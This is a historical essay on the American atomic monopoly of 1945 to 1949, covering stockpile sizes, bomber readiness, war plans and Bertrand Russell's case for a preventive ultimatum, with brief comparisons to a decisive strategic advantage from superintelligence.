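# The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949: why it was not used to dominate the world, and what that suggests about AI

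## The four years in which only the United States had atomic bombs

The American atomic monopoly began with the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 and ended with the first Soviet test, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949. Between those dates only the United States had atomic bombs, and its relations with the Soviet Union, its main rival, grew steadily worse. The American government neither stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb nor forced it to accept American terms for the postwar world.

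The political scientist George Quester devoted a book, *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), to the question of why Washington did not use threats or war to keep its monopoly, as Blackwell reports in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and government officials now regularly compare the birth of nuclear weapons, including the years of monopoly, with the possible arrival of superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

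### From Trinity to Semipalatinsk

Most of the dates between the two tests come from the historians Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, and Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*. Gentile was a serving officer in the American army when he wrote it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic bomb. |
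| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American bombers drop one bomb on Hiroshima and one on Nagasaki. |
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin signs a decree that turns the small Soviet atomic project into a crash programme. |
| September 1945 | Soviet diplomats take a hard line at the foreign ministers' meeting in London, where the Americans had hoped for a more pliable partner. |
| October 1945 | The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, approve a report that treats the bomb as a weapon against industrial areas and cities. |
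| March 1946 | The United States sets up Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would deliver the bombs. |
| April to June 1946 | American planners draft Pincher, their first plan for a war against the Soviet Union. |
| 1946 | Talks open at the United Nations on international control of atomic energy; they fail. |
| July 1948 | Truman sends B-29 bombers to Europe during the Berlin crisis. |
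| September 1948 | Truman endorses NSC 30, a policy paper under which the armed forces must be ready to use atomic weapons. |
| April 1949 | The United States commits itself to western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty. |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. |

The monopoly ended before anyone in Washington knew it. On 9 September 1949, the head of the CIA, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman the first signs in a report, since highlighted by Foreign Policy, that abnormal radioactive contamination had been found in the North Pacific. Two weeks later, Truman told the public in his *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949) that his government had always taken into account that other nations would develop atomic weapons. This was true but misleading about the timing, because intelligence analysts had not expected a Soviet test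 so soon, according to the National Security Archive.

The closing date is also a little too neat. The Soviet test ended the period in which Moscow had nothing at all, but it did not mean that Moscow had an arsenal. Holloway finds that the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for its second bomb only on 1 November 1949 and for its third on 28 December.

### What one bomb could do, and how it had to travel

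The atomic bombs of the 1940s worked by fission, splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei in a chain reaction. Holloway puts the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb at 13.5 kilotons, equivalent to 13,500 tons of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb released about 20 kilotons.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey studied both cities after the surrender, and Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* presents its findings. One bomb from one aircraft destroyed 4.7 square miles of Hiroshima and killed between 70,000 and 80,000 people by the Survey's count, though later estimates of the deaths are higher. The Nagasaki bomb destroyed 1.8 square miles and killed 35,000 to 40,000. The Survey calculated that doing the same with ordinary bombs would have taken 210 B-29s at Hiroshima and 120 at Nagasaki, each carrying ten tons. Hills had sheltered much of Nagasaki, and the Survey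 thought the same bomb would have damaged about five times the area in a large flat city, as much as 270 bombers could have damaged with ordinary bombs.

One crew could now do what had taken a fleet, and kill at an unprecedented rate. But fleets had already caused destruction on this scale. The fire raid on Tokyo of 9 March 1945, with 279 aircraft, burned 15.8 square miles, more than three times the area destroyed at Hiroshima, and left 83,600 people killed or missing. To a planner in 1946, an atomic bomb let a single aeroplane do roughly the damage of one very heavy raid, and the obvious next question was how many such raids a country the size of the Soviet Union could absorb.

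Destroying a city also did not always destroy its industry. Hiroshima's big factories stood on the outskirts, and in the Survey's chapter on the attacks, also at Atomic Archive, the investigators judged that plants responsible for nearly three-quarters of the city's industrial output could have resumed normal work within 30 days. Trains were running through Hiroshima two days after the bomb. This mattered to American planners because, as Gentile shows, their main target in a war with the Soviet Union was its capacity to make weapons and fuel, and they saw civilian suffering only as an added benefit.

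Getting the bomb to its target was also difficult. No missile could carry it, and a B-29 could not fly from the United States to Moscow and back. Pincher therefore called for advanced bases in Britain, Egypt and India, with the navy guarding their supply lines at sea. In 1947 a writer in an air force journal proposed a cruder solution, sending the crews on one-way missions. Holloway records that the United States sent no nuclear weapons abroad between 1945 and April 1951, and that the B-29s of July 1948 lacked the modifications needed to carry any. An atomic attack on the Soviet Union would thus have begun with a move to overseas airfields, where the Americans needed another government's permission to operate.

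### The armies in Europe

The Soviet Union, however, had the advantage on the ground. All three wartime allies demobilised to varying degrees, but the United States took most of its army home across an ocean. The Soviet army had ended the war in Berlin, Vienna and Prague, and it kept strong forces in eastern Germany, a short march from the Rhine, and in the countries further east.

Western Europe could have done little to stop a Soviet invasion. It had come out of the war with bombed cities, broken railways and rationed food. France was rebuilding an army almost from nothing, western Germany had none, and Britain was deep in debt. According to American studies of the early postwar years, which Gentile summarises, the Soviet Union had a considerable advantage in conventional forces over the Americans, British and French, and could easily overrun large parts of western Europe. But the studies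 predicted that Moscow would avoid a major war for several years, and that if one came, it would be through Soviet miscalculation.

The war plans followed from this. Under Pincher the Americans would have withdrawn from the continent. By 1948 their planners had changed this to a fighting retreat, in which American and British troops would try to hold at the Rhine, partly because planning to abandon friendly governments would make it hard to keep them friendly. In the plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, just after the monopoly ended, the planners still assumed that the Western allies would be too weak to hold western Europe. They would have secured Britain, held on to North Africa, bombed the Soviet Union from the air and later fought their way back onto the continent, much as they had between 1942 and 1945.

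These estimates may have been too pessimistic, since the war had devastated the Soviet Union too and planners have reasons to assume an enemy is strong. But American leaders had to act on them. They believed the United States could burn Soviet cities and the Soviet Union could take western Europe, so an American attack on Moscow would have put Paris at risk long before New York. The bomb therefore gave the United States much less than mastery, and Holloway describes it as a counterweight to Soviet military power in Europe.

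### Preventive war, ultimatum and decisive strategic advantage

A preventive war is one that a state starts when no attack is imminent, because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. A pre-emptive attack is a first strike against an enemy that the attacker believes is about to attack. An ultimatum is a threat of war unless the other side accepts stated terms, which in the proposals of the 1940s were chiefly the international control of atomic weapons. Strategists class an ultimatum as compellence, a threat meant to force an act, as distinct from deterrence, a threat meant to prevent one. They generally consider compellence harder because the threatened government has to give way publicly. This seems to have been true of Stalin, who by Holloway's account grew more stubborn after Hiroshima because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite further pressure.

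People at the time used these words loosely, sometimes to their advantage. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of the bombing survey's report on the air war against Japan, argued in it that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it builds a force intended to eventually destroy America. By that standard, nearly any preventive war counts as self-defence. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, forwarded to Truman a proposal to make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack on the United States. Gentile interprets "retaliation" as a hedge that let Forrestal describe a first strike without quite recommending one.

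The term "decisive strategic advantage" is much newer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination", as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). Bostrom was writing about AI, but Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, interprets him as including governments as well as machines among the contestants, so we can reasonably ask whether the United States had such an advantage in 1945. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals about AI, borrow a fuller definition from a forthcoming work by Coates, in which the holder can secure its "preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely. In other words, a decisive strategic advantage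 is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals together, and to keep that position.

Under the second half of the definition, a lead that expires after four years fails the test unless its holder could have used those years to make it permanent. People disagree about whether the United States could have done so. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities with its first few weapons and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would more likely have overrun the rest of Europe. A forum thread is weak evidence about 1945, but professional historians disagree on the same point.

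Patell and Guest also argue that to have a decisive strategic advantage, a state must bring the harm it expects from retaliation below a disastrous level. Until August 1949 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. But it could have retaliated with its army in Germany, harming America's allies.

### Three things that "using" the monopoly could have meant

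People who ask why the United States did not use its monopoly often have different uses in mind. The most limited was to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The Americans would have had to find and destroy the Soviet laboratories and reactors, or frighten Stalin into admitting inspectors, but they would not have had to occupy the country or change its government. Soviet physicists would still have known how to build a bomb, however, and the work could have started again. Quester, in Blackwell's summary, judged that a preventive war would have been "much less than the once-and-for-all solution" to the problem of nuclear weapons. To remain the only country with the bomb, the United States would also have had to restrain an ally, Britain, which tested one in October 1952.

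Dictating a political settlement would have taken more. If Washington had demanded a Soviet withdrawal from eastern Europe, free elections in Poland and a united Germany on Western terms, Stalin would have had to surrender land that his army already held and that millions had died to win. The threat would have had to outweigh that loss even after the first crisis passed, because a government that gives way under threat has reason to try to recover what it gave up once the threat fades. Somebody would also have had to police the settlement on the ground, including supervising the elections, which bombers could not do.

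The largest aim was to govern the world. Bostrom calls a single top-level authority that no one can effectively challenge a singleton, and Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* presents the American monopoly as a chance to create one. Some people supported the idea at the time, and not all of them were power-hungry. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was prepared to see the United States threaten war, saw world government as the solution. According to Blackwell, his chief purpose was to make a third world war impossible, and a democratic Russia came second. Governing the world would have meant authority over friends and neutrals as well as enemies, with no end date. Of the three aims, it is the only one that by its nature requires a decisive strategic advantage in full.

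Each aim needs more power than the one before, but some steps are larger than others. One successful air campaign might have been enough to delay the Soviet bomb by some years. Preventing it forever would have required inspectors inside every industrial country, backed by someone able to punish cheats, which is already a fair part of a world government. Whether the monopoly was strong enough therefore depends on the aim and on how long the result had to last.

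There are four main explanations of why the United States did not use its monopoly to dominate the world. The first is that it had too few bombs, and too few means of delivering them, to defeat the Soviet Union. The second is that politics and morality held the government back. Quester, for example, thought that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The third is that American leaders felt no urgency because they expected the Soviet project to take years longer than it did. The fourth is that the United States did use its monopoly, but for ends well short of domination.

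## The proposals to use the monopoly before it ended

Some people wanted the United States to act while it was still the only country with the bomb, and Bertrand Russell gave the fullest reasons. He called for threats of war even though he had opposed the First World War and many readers took him for a pacifist. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, describes him as a "non-absolute" pacifist, someone who thinks wars are evil but accepts a few as necessary. Russell had already made an exception for the war against Hitler. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, counts more than a dozen public statements that Russell made about Russia and war between 1945 and 1948. His argument in them rests on four premises.

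### Russell's four premises

The first premise is that an atomic war between two armed blocs would ruin civilisation. On 1 September 1945, less than a month after Hiroshima, Russell wrote to his friend Gamel Brenan that the next war would begin with the total destruction of London and leave a world without civilised people. The bombs of 1945 could not have done this, but Russell was thinking of a war some years away, when both sides would have had time to build many more. He was sure that the Soviet Union would soon learn to make the bomb, and he thought agreements not to use it were pointless because nobody would keep them.

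Russell then claimed that only a world authority could prevent such a war. The authority would deal only with international security, but it would hold the most modern weapons and could force unwilling states to comply. Its members would give up the right to arm themselves and make war, though they could keep their own form of government, including socialism. He thought a Western alliance might protect its members for a time but could never secure lasting peace.

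His third premise was that only the United States could create this authority, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle. Russell compared Stalin to Hitler. He had supported appeasement in the 1930s and regretted it, and he believed that American isolation had encouraged Hitler's attacks. Albert Einstein also hoped for a world government, but he wanted to invite the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, to set up the organisation without it while still working for its entry. Blitz thinks Einstein was putting off the hardest problem, and points out that most states accepted the League of Nations and the United Nations only in the aftermath of world wars. The criticism is fair, but the same history suggests that creating Russell's authority might have required a third world war.

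Russell thought the opportunity would soon be gone. In a 1947 speech, he said that if the rest of the world insisted on international control of atomic energy "to the point of going to war", the Soviet government would very probably give way. If it refused and the West went to war within a year or two, only one side would have atomic bombs and the war might be short enough to avoid utter ruin. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that he wanted an alliance strong enough to tell Russia to join on the alliance's terms or face war. He was right that little time remained, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than two years later.

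If all four premises are true, waiting is more dangerous than issuing an ultimatum, because it leads to a much larger war later against the same enemy. Russell's terms were milder than the word "ultimatum" suggests, since he was not asking the Soviet Union to surrender its territory or give up communism. He also held that a war was justified only if the other side had refused peaceful persuasion, the war could be won without complete exhaustion, the world government would be democratic, and the purpose was to make future wars less likely.

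Russell's argument is weakest on how Stalin would respond. In a 1947 article, the American diplomat George Kennan proposed containment, a patient and firm resistance to Soviet expansion. He warned that threats could make the Kremlin unable to yield without losing too much prestige, even if it saw that yielding was sensible. Blitz finds that Russell never answered Kennan and counts this as a weakness in Russell's case. Kennan's warning also fits Holloway's account of Stalin's stubbornness after Hiroshima.

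### Threat of war or preventive war?

People still disagree about what Russell was advocating. Perkins distinguishes three positions. The first is that the West should attack the Soviet Union whatever it does. The second is that the West should threaten war and attack unless the Soviet Union accepts international control, with the expectation that it will accept. The third is the same policy with the expectation that it will refuse. Perkins argues that Russell never held the first position and that he publicly held the second from 1945 to 1947. Perkins is willing to call the second a kind of preventive war, though a less warlike one than critics usually attribute to Russell.

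Blitz rejects the label. He argues that Russell proposed a conditional threat meant to avoid a war, and that this was true whatever the odds of Soviet agreement. He compares Russell to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession, rather than a prosecutor who asks the court to impose it. The philosopher Douglas Lackey thought that an ultimatum demanding the end of Soviet sovereignty was hardly different from a call for war, because no government would accept it. Perkins replies that Russell was demanding that the Soviets give up only part of their sovereignty, the right to arm and fight.

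Russell became less hopeful in 1948. The communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia, and Moscow was still refusing the Baruch Plan, the American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. In March he repeated the case for a threat but offered "no opinion" on whether the Soviet Union would comply. His essay "The Outlook for Mankind", published in April, ranked the possible outcomes. He preferred a stable division of the world into two zones, which he thought unlikely but which is roughly what happened. His second choice was a war soon that the Americans won, and his third was a war that the Soviet Union won. He thought the worst outcome was a draw, after which both sides would prepare to fight again. Ranking a Soviet victory above a draw fits poorly with his remark that November that submission to the Soviet Union was unthinkable.

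In May 1948 Russell went further in a private letter to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist. He doubted that the Russians would yield without a war, which he expected to leave western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", and he thought the war would be worthwhile "even at such a price". The letter is the most damaging document for Russell's defenders. Perkins considers it the only place where Russell clearly recommended a threat that he expected to fail. Blitz treats it as a private outburst during the Berlin crisis.

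The public row began after Russell spoke at Westminster School in London in November 1948. He urged the West to strengthen its alliance so that the Russians would see they could not win a war. When someone asked about Britain's chances in another war, he listed three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a war afterwards, or submission. He left little doubt that he preferred the first. Newspapers reported that he had called for an atomic attack, which he denied within days. In his 1950 Nobel lecture he joked that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks. In 1953 he called the story "a Communist invention".

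In 1959, a BBC interviewer asked Russell whether he had advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union. He replied that it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it. He said he had forgotten this when he made his earlier denials. His biographer Ronald Clark concluded that Russell had been trying to hide his record. Perkins finds the forgetting hard to believe, because Russell had openly admitted in a 1951 letter that he once hoped threats would work. He suspects Russell wanted to draw attention away from the letter to Marseille. Blitz thinks Russell's critics had worn him down until he accepted their description of his views.

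The dispute matters more for Russell's reputation than for judging the policy, because any serious threat of war carries some chance of having to fight one. Russell accepted that chance, telling the BBC interviewer that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

### Burnham and the Bikini board

James Burnham, an American political writer and former Trotskyist, was less interested in a democratic world government. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), he argued that atomic weapons would be safe only in the hands of a single power, and that only the United States or the Soviet Union could be that power. He wanted the United States to build a world empire before the Soviet Union could, and he was willing to call it an empire. Most of his reasoning was similar to Russell's.

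Some American officers wanted to be able to strike first because they saw no way to stop an atomic bomber. In the summer of 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini atoll in the Pacific, in tests named Operation Crossroads. The Joint Chiefs appointed a board under Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to evaluate the results. As Gentile recounts, the board concluded that atomic bombs, used with other weapons of mass destruction, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". It wanted the country to revise what it counted as an act of aggression. The board wrote that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense" and that the United States had to be ready to use them before an enemy could do significant damage.

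The board had finished the report by August 1947. That month the Division of Military Application's *Final Report of the JCS Evaluation Board for Operation CROSSROADS* (1947) recommended cuts to it to protect technical secrets. Gentile dates the report to December, which seems to come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Proposed Release of an Extracted Version of the Final Report* (1947), a paper of 29 December about publishing a shortened text.

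When the Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House, they bracketed the paragraphs on striking first so that Truman would consider them carefully. They wrote in their covering letter that a substantial move towards preventive war was a political decision for the president. They did not argue against such a move. Forrestal's proposal on atomic "retaliation" was his summary of these paragraphs.

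It is less clear that the board was recommending preventive war in the strict sense. Its wording would cover an attack on bombers about to take off, which is pre-emption, and also an attack on a country that was merely building them. Much would have depended on how Congress redefined aggression. The board also suggested that the United States could stay safe by working to stay ahead, which would give it less reason to attack before a rival caught up. The National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads* quotes the board as saying that the country could keep its dominance in atomic warfare "only by unflagging effort to hold that leadership".

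Similar ideas appeared elsewhere in the armed forces. In a February 1947 paper on preparing industry for war, the Joint Chiefs wrote that if war was practically at hand, early American entry would bring important military advantages. The following year an air force colonel, Matthew Deichelmann, wanted to "enlighten" the public so that it would allow action against an enemy preparing to attack. General Anderson and the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, made the case for preventive war in public only in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. The strategist Bernard Brodie later described its supporters in these years as a very small but earnest minority. Truman was not among them, and wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace".

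### The expected cost of waiting

Russell and the officers both compared a smaller war now with a larger one later. The expected harm of a policy is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Blitz, drawing on the philosopher R. M. Hare, sets out four outcomes, according to whether the West makes a threat and whether a war follows, but he gives no numbers. The numbers below are invented, only to show which assumptions matter.

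Suppose a war during the monopoly would kill 20 million people, and one after both sides had large arsenals would kill 400 million. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the Soviet Union refuses the ultimatum, in which case the United States attacks and wins, and a 10 per cent chance that the larger war comes later anyway because the settlement breaks down. The expected deaths from an ultimatum are then half of 20 million plus a tenth of 400 million, or 50 million. The expected deaths from waiting depend on how likely the larger war is if the United States does nothing.

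| Assumed chance of a later atomic war if the United States waits | Expected deaths from waiting | Expected deaths from an ultimatum | Policy with fewer expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 240 million | 50 million | Ultimatum |
| 30% | 120 million | 50 million | Ultimatum |
| 12.5% | 50 million | 50 million | Equal |
| 5% | 20 million | 50 million | Waiting |

In general, an ultimatum leads to fewer expected deaths than waiting when *p* is greater than *r* + *qE*/*L*. Here *p* is the chance of the later war if the United States waits, *r* is the chance of that war after an ultimatum, *q* is the chance that the Soviet Union refuses the ultimatum, *E* is the number of deaths in an early war, and *L* is the number in a later one.

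Russell's critics argued a great deal about whether Stalin would have given way, but the answer makes little difference to the break-even value of *p*. It would be 10 per cent if Stalin were certain to accept and 15 per cent if he were certain to refuse. The death toll of the early war matters more. If the Soviet army overran western Europe and the early war killed 200 million people, the break-even value would rise to 35 per cent. Even then, a person who thought a later war more likely than not would choose the ultimatum. Russell thought war more likely than not at least for a time, since in the early 1950s he put the chances at six to four.

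So the conclusion depends mostly on *p*, and nobody in 1947 had a good way to estimate it. No two countries had ever faced each other with atomic bombs. An estimate had to come from a view of Stalin's character, an analogy with the 1930s, or a guess about whether fear of the bomb would make both sides careful. The absence of a third world war is evidence against Russell's estimate but does not refute it, because an event with a 60 per cent probability still fails to happen two times in five.

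The mathematician John von Neumann apparently treated the later war as certain. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?", he is supposed to have said of the Soviet Union. Blitz traces the remark through two later books to C. Blair's article "Passing of a Great Mind" in *Life* magazine. It is therefore a journalist's report, and the usual date of about 1950 would put it after the Soviet test. But if *p* is 100 per cent, as the remark implies, delay only makes the enemy stronger and no Soviet concession could make any difference, whereas Russell always left the Soviet Union a way to avoid the war.

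The example also illustrates Hare's point that it can be right to threaten something that it would be wrong to do. Suppose that *p* is 14 per cent. Waiting then leads to 56 million expected deaths and making the threat leads to 50 million, so the threat looks better. But if Stalin refuses, going to war leads to 60 million (20 million at once, plus a tenth of 400 million), which is worse than backing down. A president who cared only about these figures would make the threat and hope that nobody tested it. Stalin could work this out too, and a threat he did not believe would achieve very little.

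The arithmetic also ignores the difference between deaths that the United States would cause on purpose and deaths in a war that might never come. Many people would want much stronger evidence before choosing the first to avoid the second.

### Inspectors inside the Soviet Union

The assumption that a settlement had only a 10 per cent chance of breaking down was optimistic. The main objection to an ultimatum is that Stalin's agreement would have meant little without inspection and enforcement inside the Soviet Union, which would have had to continue for as long as anyone there knew how to build a bomb.

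At the beginning of 1946, American military planners drafted the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* after consulting General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project. They could find no realistic inspection system that would guarantee against secret production of bombs. Peaceful atomic plants contained the same materials that bombs needed, and a government could divert them gradually. An inspection system that was 99 per cent effective would still be "no guarantee". The planners also doubted that any great power would trust the reports of foreign inspectors. They did not want foreign inspectors in American factories, where the inspectors would learn commercial secrets as well as atomic ones.

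Someone would also have had to punish any violation that inspectors found. The planners considered sanctions as vital as inspection, but the Soviet Union could veto any action by the United Nations. The other powers would then have had to agree among themselves to act, after the United Nations system had already broken down. In practice, each serious violation would have returned American leaders to the original choice between war and backing down, except that the Soviet Union might by then have had a few hidden bombs. If the United States had given up its own bombs under the agreement, as the Baruch Plan eventually required, it would also have lost the weapons that made the first threat work.

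Russell wanted the world authority to keep atomic weapons, so that it could still enforce the agreement after the American monopoly ended. Once the Soviet Union had joined the authority or been defeated, he wrote in 1945, a few atomic bombs would quickly end any war that broke out. On this view, inspectors could miss some hidden bombs as long as they prevented anyone from building an arsenal large enough to fight the authority. Russell also did not expect to police a hostile population forever. At Westminster School he suggested that schools and foreign travel could re-educate all of Russia in about thirty years.

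An advocate could add that the alternative to imperfect inspection was no inspection. The planners thought that every effort had to continue, because failure would mean an atomic arms race. They agreed with Russell that the only complete solution was a world state to which all nations surrendered enough of their sovereignty. They called this "as yet apparently unattainable", but Russell thought that for a year or two a threat might achieve it.

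His answer works better after a war than after a successful threat. The victors could occupy a defeated Soviet Union, dismantle its laboratories and keep inspectors there. But if Stalin gave way without fighting, he would keep his army, secret police and physicists, and have a new reason to want a bomb. In the example above, suppose the chance of a later war is 40 per cent after a peaceful agreement, and still 10 per cent after an American victory. The expected deaths from an ultimatum then rise from 50 million to 110 million, and the break-even value of *p* rises from 12.5 to 27.5 per cent.

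Russell publicly hoped that the Soviet Union would yield without a war, but that outcome would have been the hardest to enforce. Reliable inspection would probably have required the United States to win a war and then occupy the largest country in the world, and its own war plans began with a retreat from continental Europe.

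## The view that the advantage was not decisive

The simplest explanation of American restraint is that the United States could not have beaten the Soviet Union quickly. It had few atomic bombs, few aircraft that could carry them and few crews who could hit a target. These shortages were severe until the last year of the monopoly, and many of the officers planning to use the bombs did not know how severe they were.

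### The stockpile, year by year

American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) recounts that the number of bombs was so secret that Truman learned the true state of the stockpile only in 1947. The totals for 1949 and later stayed secret until 1994, according to the Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Number of Nuclear Warheads in the U.S. Stockpile* (2000). The official figures below come from the department's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The last column comes from *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by NRDC, an American environmental group.

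| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs built | Combined yield (kilotons) | NRDC's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4,190 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9,530 | 369 |

Gartner repeats NRDC's numbers in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard statistical reference. They probably differ from the official counts because they describe a different time of year. Norris, Cochran and Arkin, in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, date the figure of 13 bombs to the end of June 1947, and Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, gives barely fifty for June 1948. So the official counts seem to be mid-year figures, at least from 1946, while NRDC labels its own as end-of-year figures. NRDC's figures also look like averages of the official counts for the summers before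 and after, because each is halfway between the two, rounded up where necessary. For example, 110 is halfway between 50 and 170. Estimating between the summer counts in the same way gives the United States about 190 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

Other high figures were guesses. In the 1980s, when the totals were still secret, Norris and his co-authors estimated the 1950 stockpile at seven hundred, more than twice the official number.

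Even the official count overstates American strength in the early years, because a bomb in the stockpile was not necessarily ready to drop. In April 1947 the United States probably had the parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled.

### How many bombs the air force wanted

In September 1945, within two weeks of Japan's surrender, Army Air Forces planners worked out how many atomic bombs the United States needed. They assumed the enemy would be the Soviet Union and listed 66 cities that they estimated produced 95 per cent of Soviet aircraft and 97 per cent of Soviet tanks. Their study survives in the Manhattan Engineer District's *Stockpile, Storage, and Military Characteristics* (1980), a file from the wartime bomb project.

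Fifteen of the cities had first priority. The planners allowed three bombs each for ten of these, two each for four and one for the last, for a total of 39. Destroying all 66 cities would take 204. The planners added ten bombs for bases that an enemy might set up in the Western Hemisphere and ten for cutting off a battlefield at places such as the Suez Canal. This raised the totals to 59 for the first-priority cities and 224 for all 66.

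The planners then allowed for lost bombers and inaccurate bombing. The worst loss on any one raid in the early American campaign over Europe had been 28 per cent of the bombers, and the planners assumed 35 per cent over the Soviet Union. They expected three-quarters of the bombs dropped to fall within 3,500 feet of the aiming point. If 65 per cent of the bombers got through and 75 per cent of their bombs were accurate, a little under half of all the bombs would be effective, and the planners used a figure of 48 per cent. Dividing 59 and 224 by 0.48 gave them a minimum of 123 bombs and an optimum of 466.

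Groves replied on 26 September that the number was excessive. He thought the planners had underrated the bomb and should assume it would destroy at least twice the area they had allowed for. He also argued that an attacker did not have to flatten a whole city to make it useless, since Hiroshima "no longer exists as a city". Groves gave no number of his own, but the historian Alex Wellerstein recalculated the requirement on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Assuming one successful bomb per city and the same allowance for failure, he lowered the minimum to 73 bombs and the optimum to 179.

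Groves was probably right about cities but less right about factories. The planners wanted to stop Soviet arms production, but most of Hiroshima's industrial capacity had survived the bomb. They also admitted that reliable facts about Soviet industry were extremely scarce, and some of their figures came from before the war.

By either standard, the United States had too few bombs for most of the monopoly. It did not have even Wellerstein's 73 until after the summer of 1948. If production was steady, it passed the air force's minimum of 123 early in 1949 and reached 179 at about the time of the Soviet test.

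### Why there were so few

Nearly all the bombs in the early stockpile were versions of Fat Man, the type dropped on Nagasaki. Shaped blocks of high explosive crushed the bomb's plutonium core, and a small device called an initiator then released neutrons at the right instant to start the chain reaction. Norris and colleagues report that the explosive blocks and initiators were both in short supply after the war, and that acceptable new blocks arrived only in April 1947.

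The initiators contained polonium, which loses half its radioactivity about every 138 days, so the project had to keep making new ones. Both the polonium and the plutonium came from Hanford, in Washington State. American Diplomacy reports that in 1946 the country had fewer than a dozen cores, and that for a time technical trouble seemed likely to shut down at least part of Hanford. Many of the scientists who had built the first bombs were returning to their universities, and Groves was struggling to keep the essential parts of the wartime project going.

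The weapon was close to a laboratory model. The Mark III, the first postwar production version of Fat Man, was too large and heavy, had a weak tail and took a long time to assemble. Scientists who could have been designing better bombs spent much of their time writing manuals for this one and teaching military teams to put it together.

Two design changes eased the shortage. By the end of 1947 the United States was making composite cores, which combined plutonium with highly enriched uranium. It had more uranium than plutonium, and uranium was cheaper. The other change was the levitated core, which was separated by a gap from the metal around it. The metal picked up speed across the gap before it struck the core, as a hammer does during a swing, and the same amount of nuclear material released 75 per cent more energy. American scientists tested both ideas in the Pacific in April and May 1948,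 in the Sandstone series, and then used them in the Mark IV, the first mass-produced atomic bomb. Production began in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

### Bombers that missed Dayton

According to Battle, Strategic Air Command had only 22 aircraft able to carry atomic bombs in 1947, and half the men it was supposed to have. There were even fewer bombs, and the command did not control them. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the wartime project, controlled both the weapons and their assembly. Before an attack, the commission would have had to release the bombs, and teams of specialists would have had to assemble them.

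When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in the autumn of 1948, he found a few groups of B-29s with half their aircraft out of action and crews only partly trained, according to *Bomber* (Meilinger, 2012). In a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, most of the bombers missed the target by a mile (5,280 feet) or more, even though nobody was shooting at them. The planners of 1945 had expected three-quarters of the bombs to fall within 3,500 feet.

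Finding a Soviet city would have been harder. Battle writes that the crews' target folders were out of date and often wrong. The United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949, and the air force relied heavily on Project Wringer, a huge effort to interview former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought the Soviets.

In October 1948 Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the navy, said he doubted whether unescorted bombers could fight their way deep into the Soviet Union and hit targets "whose locations are not accurately known". The navy was then competing with the air force for money, which gave him a motive to say so. But LeMay, who had every reason to defend his bombers, found much in his first months commanding them that supported Denfeld's doubts.

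### From Pincher to Trojan

The war plans became more detailed as the stockpile grew, but the planners usually wanted more than they had. In 1946, under a plan called Pincher, the air force picked 17 cities with two-thirds of Soviet oil production as the first atomic targets. One of its generals, Frank Everest, conceded that it would not soon have enough aircraft to use all the bases marked on the charts. The Joint Chiefs never formally approved Pincher's ideas about how to fight the war.

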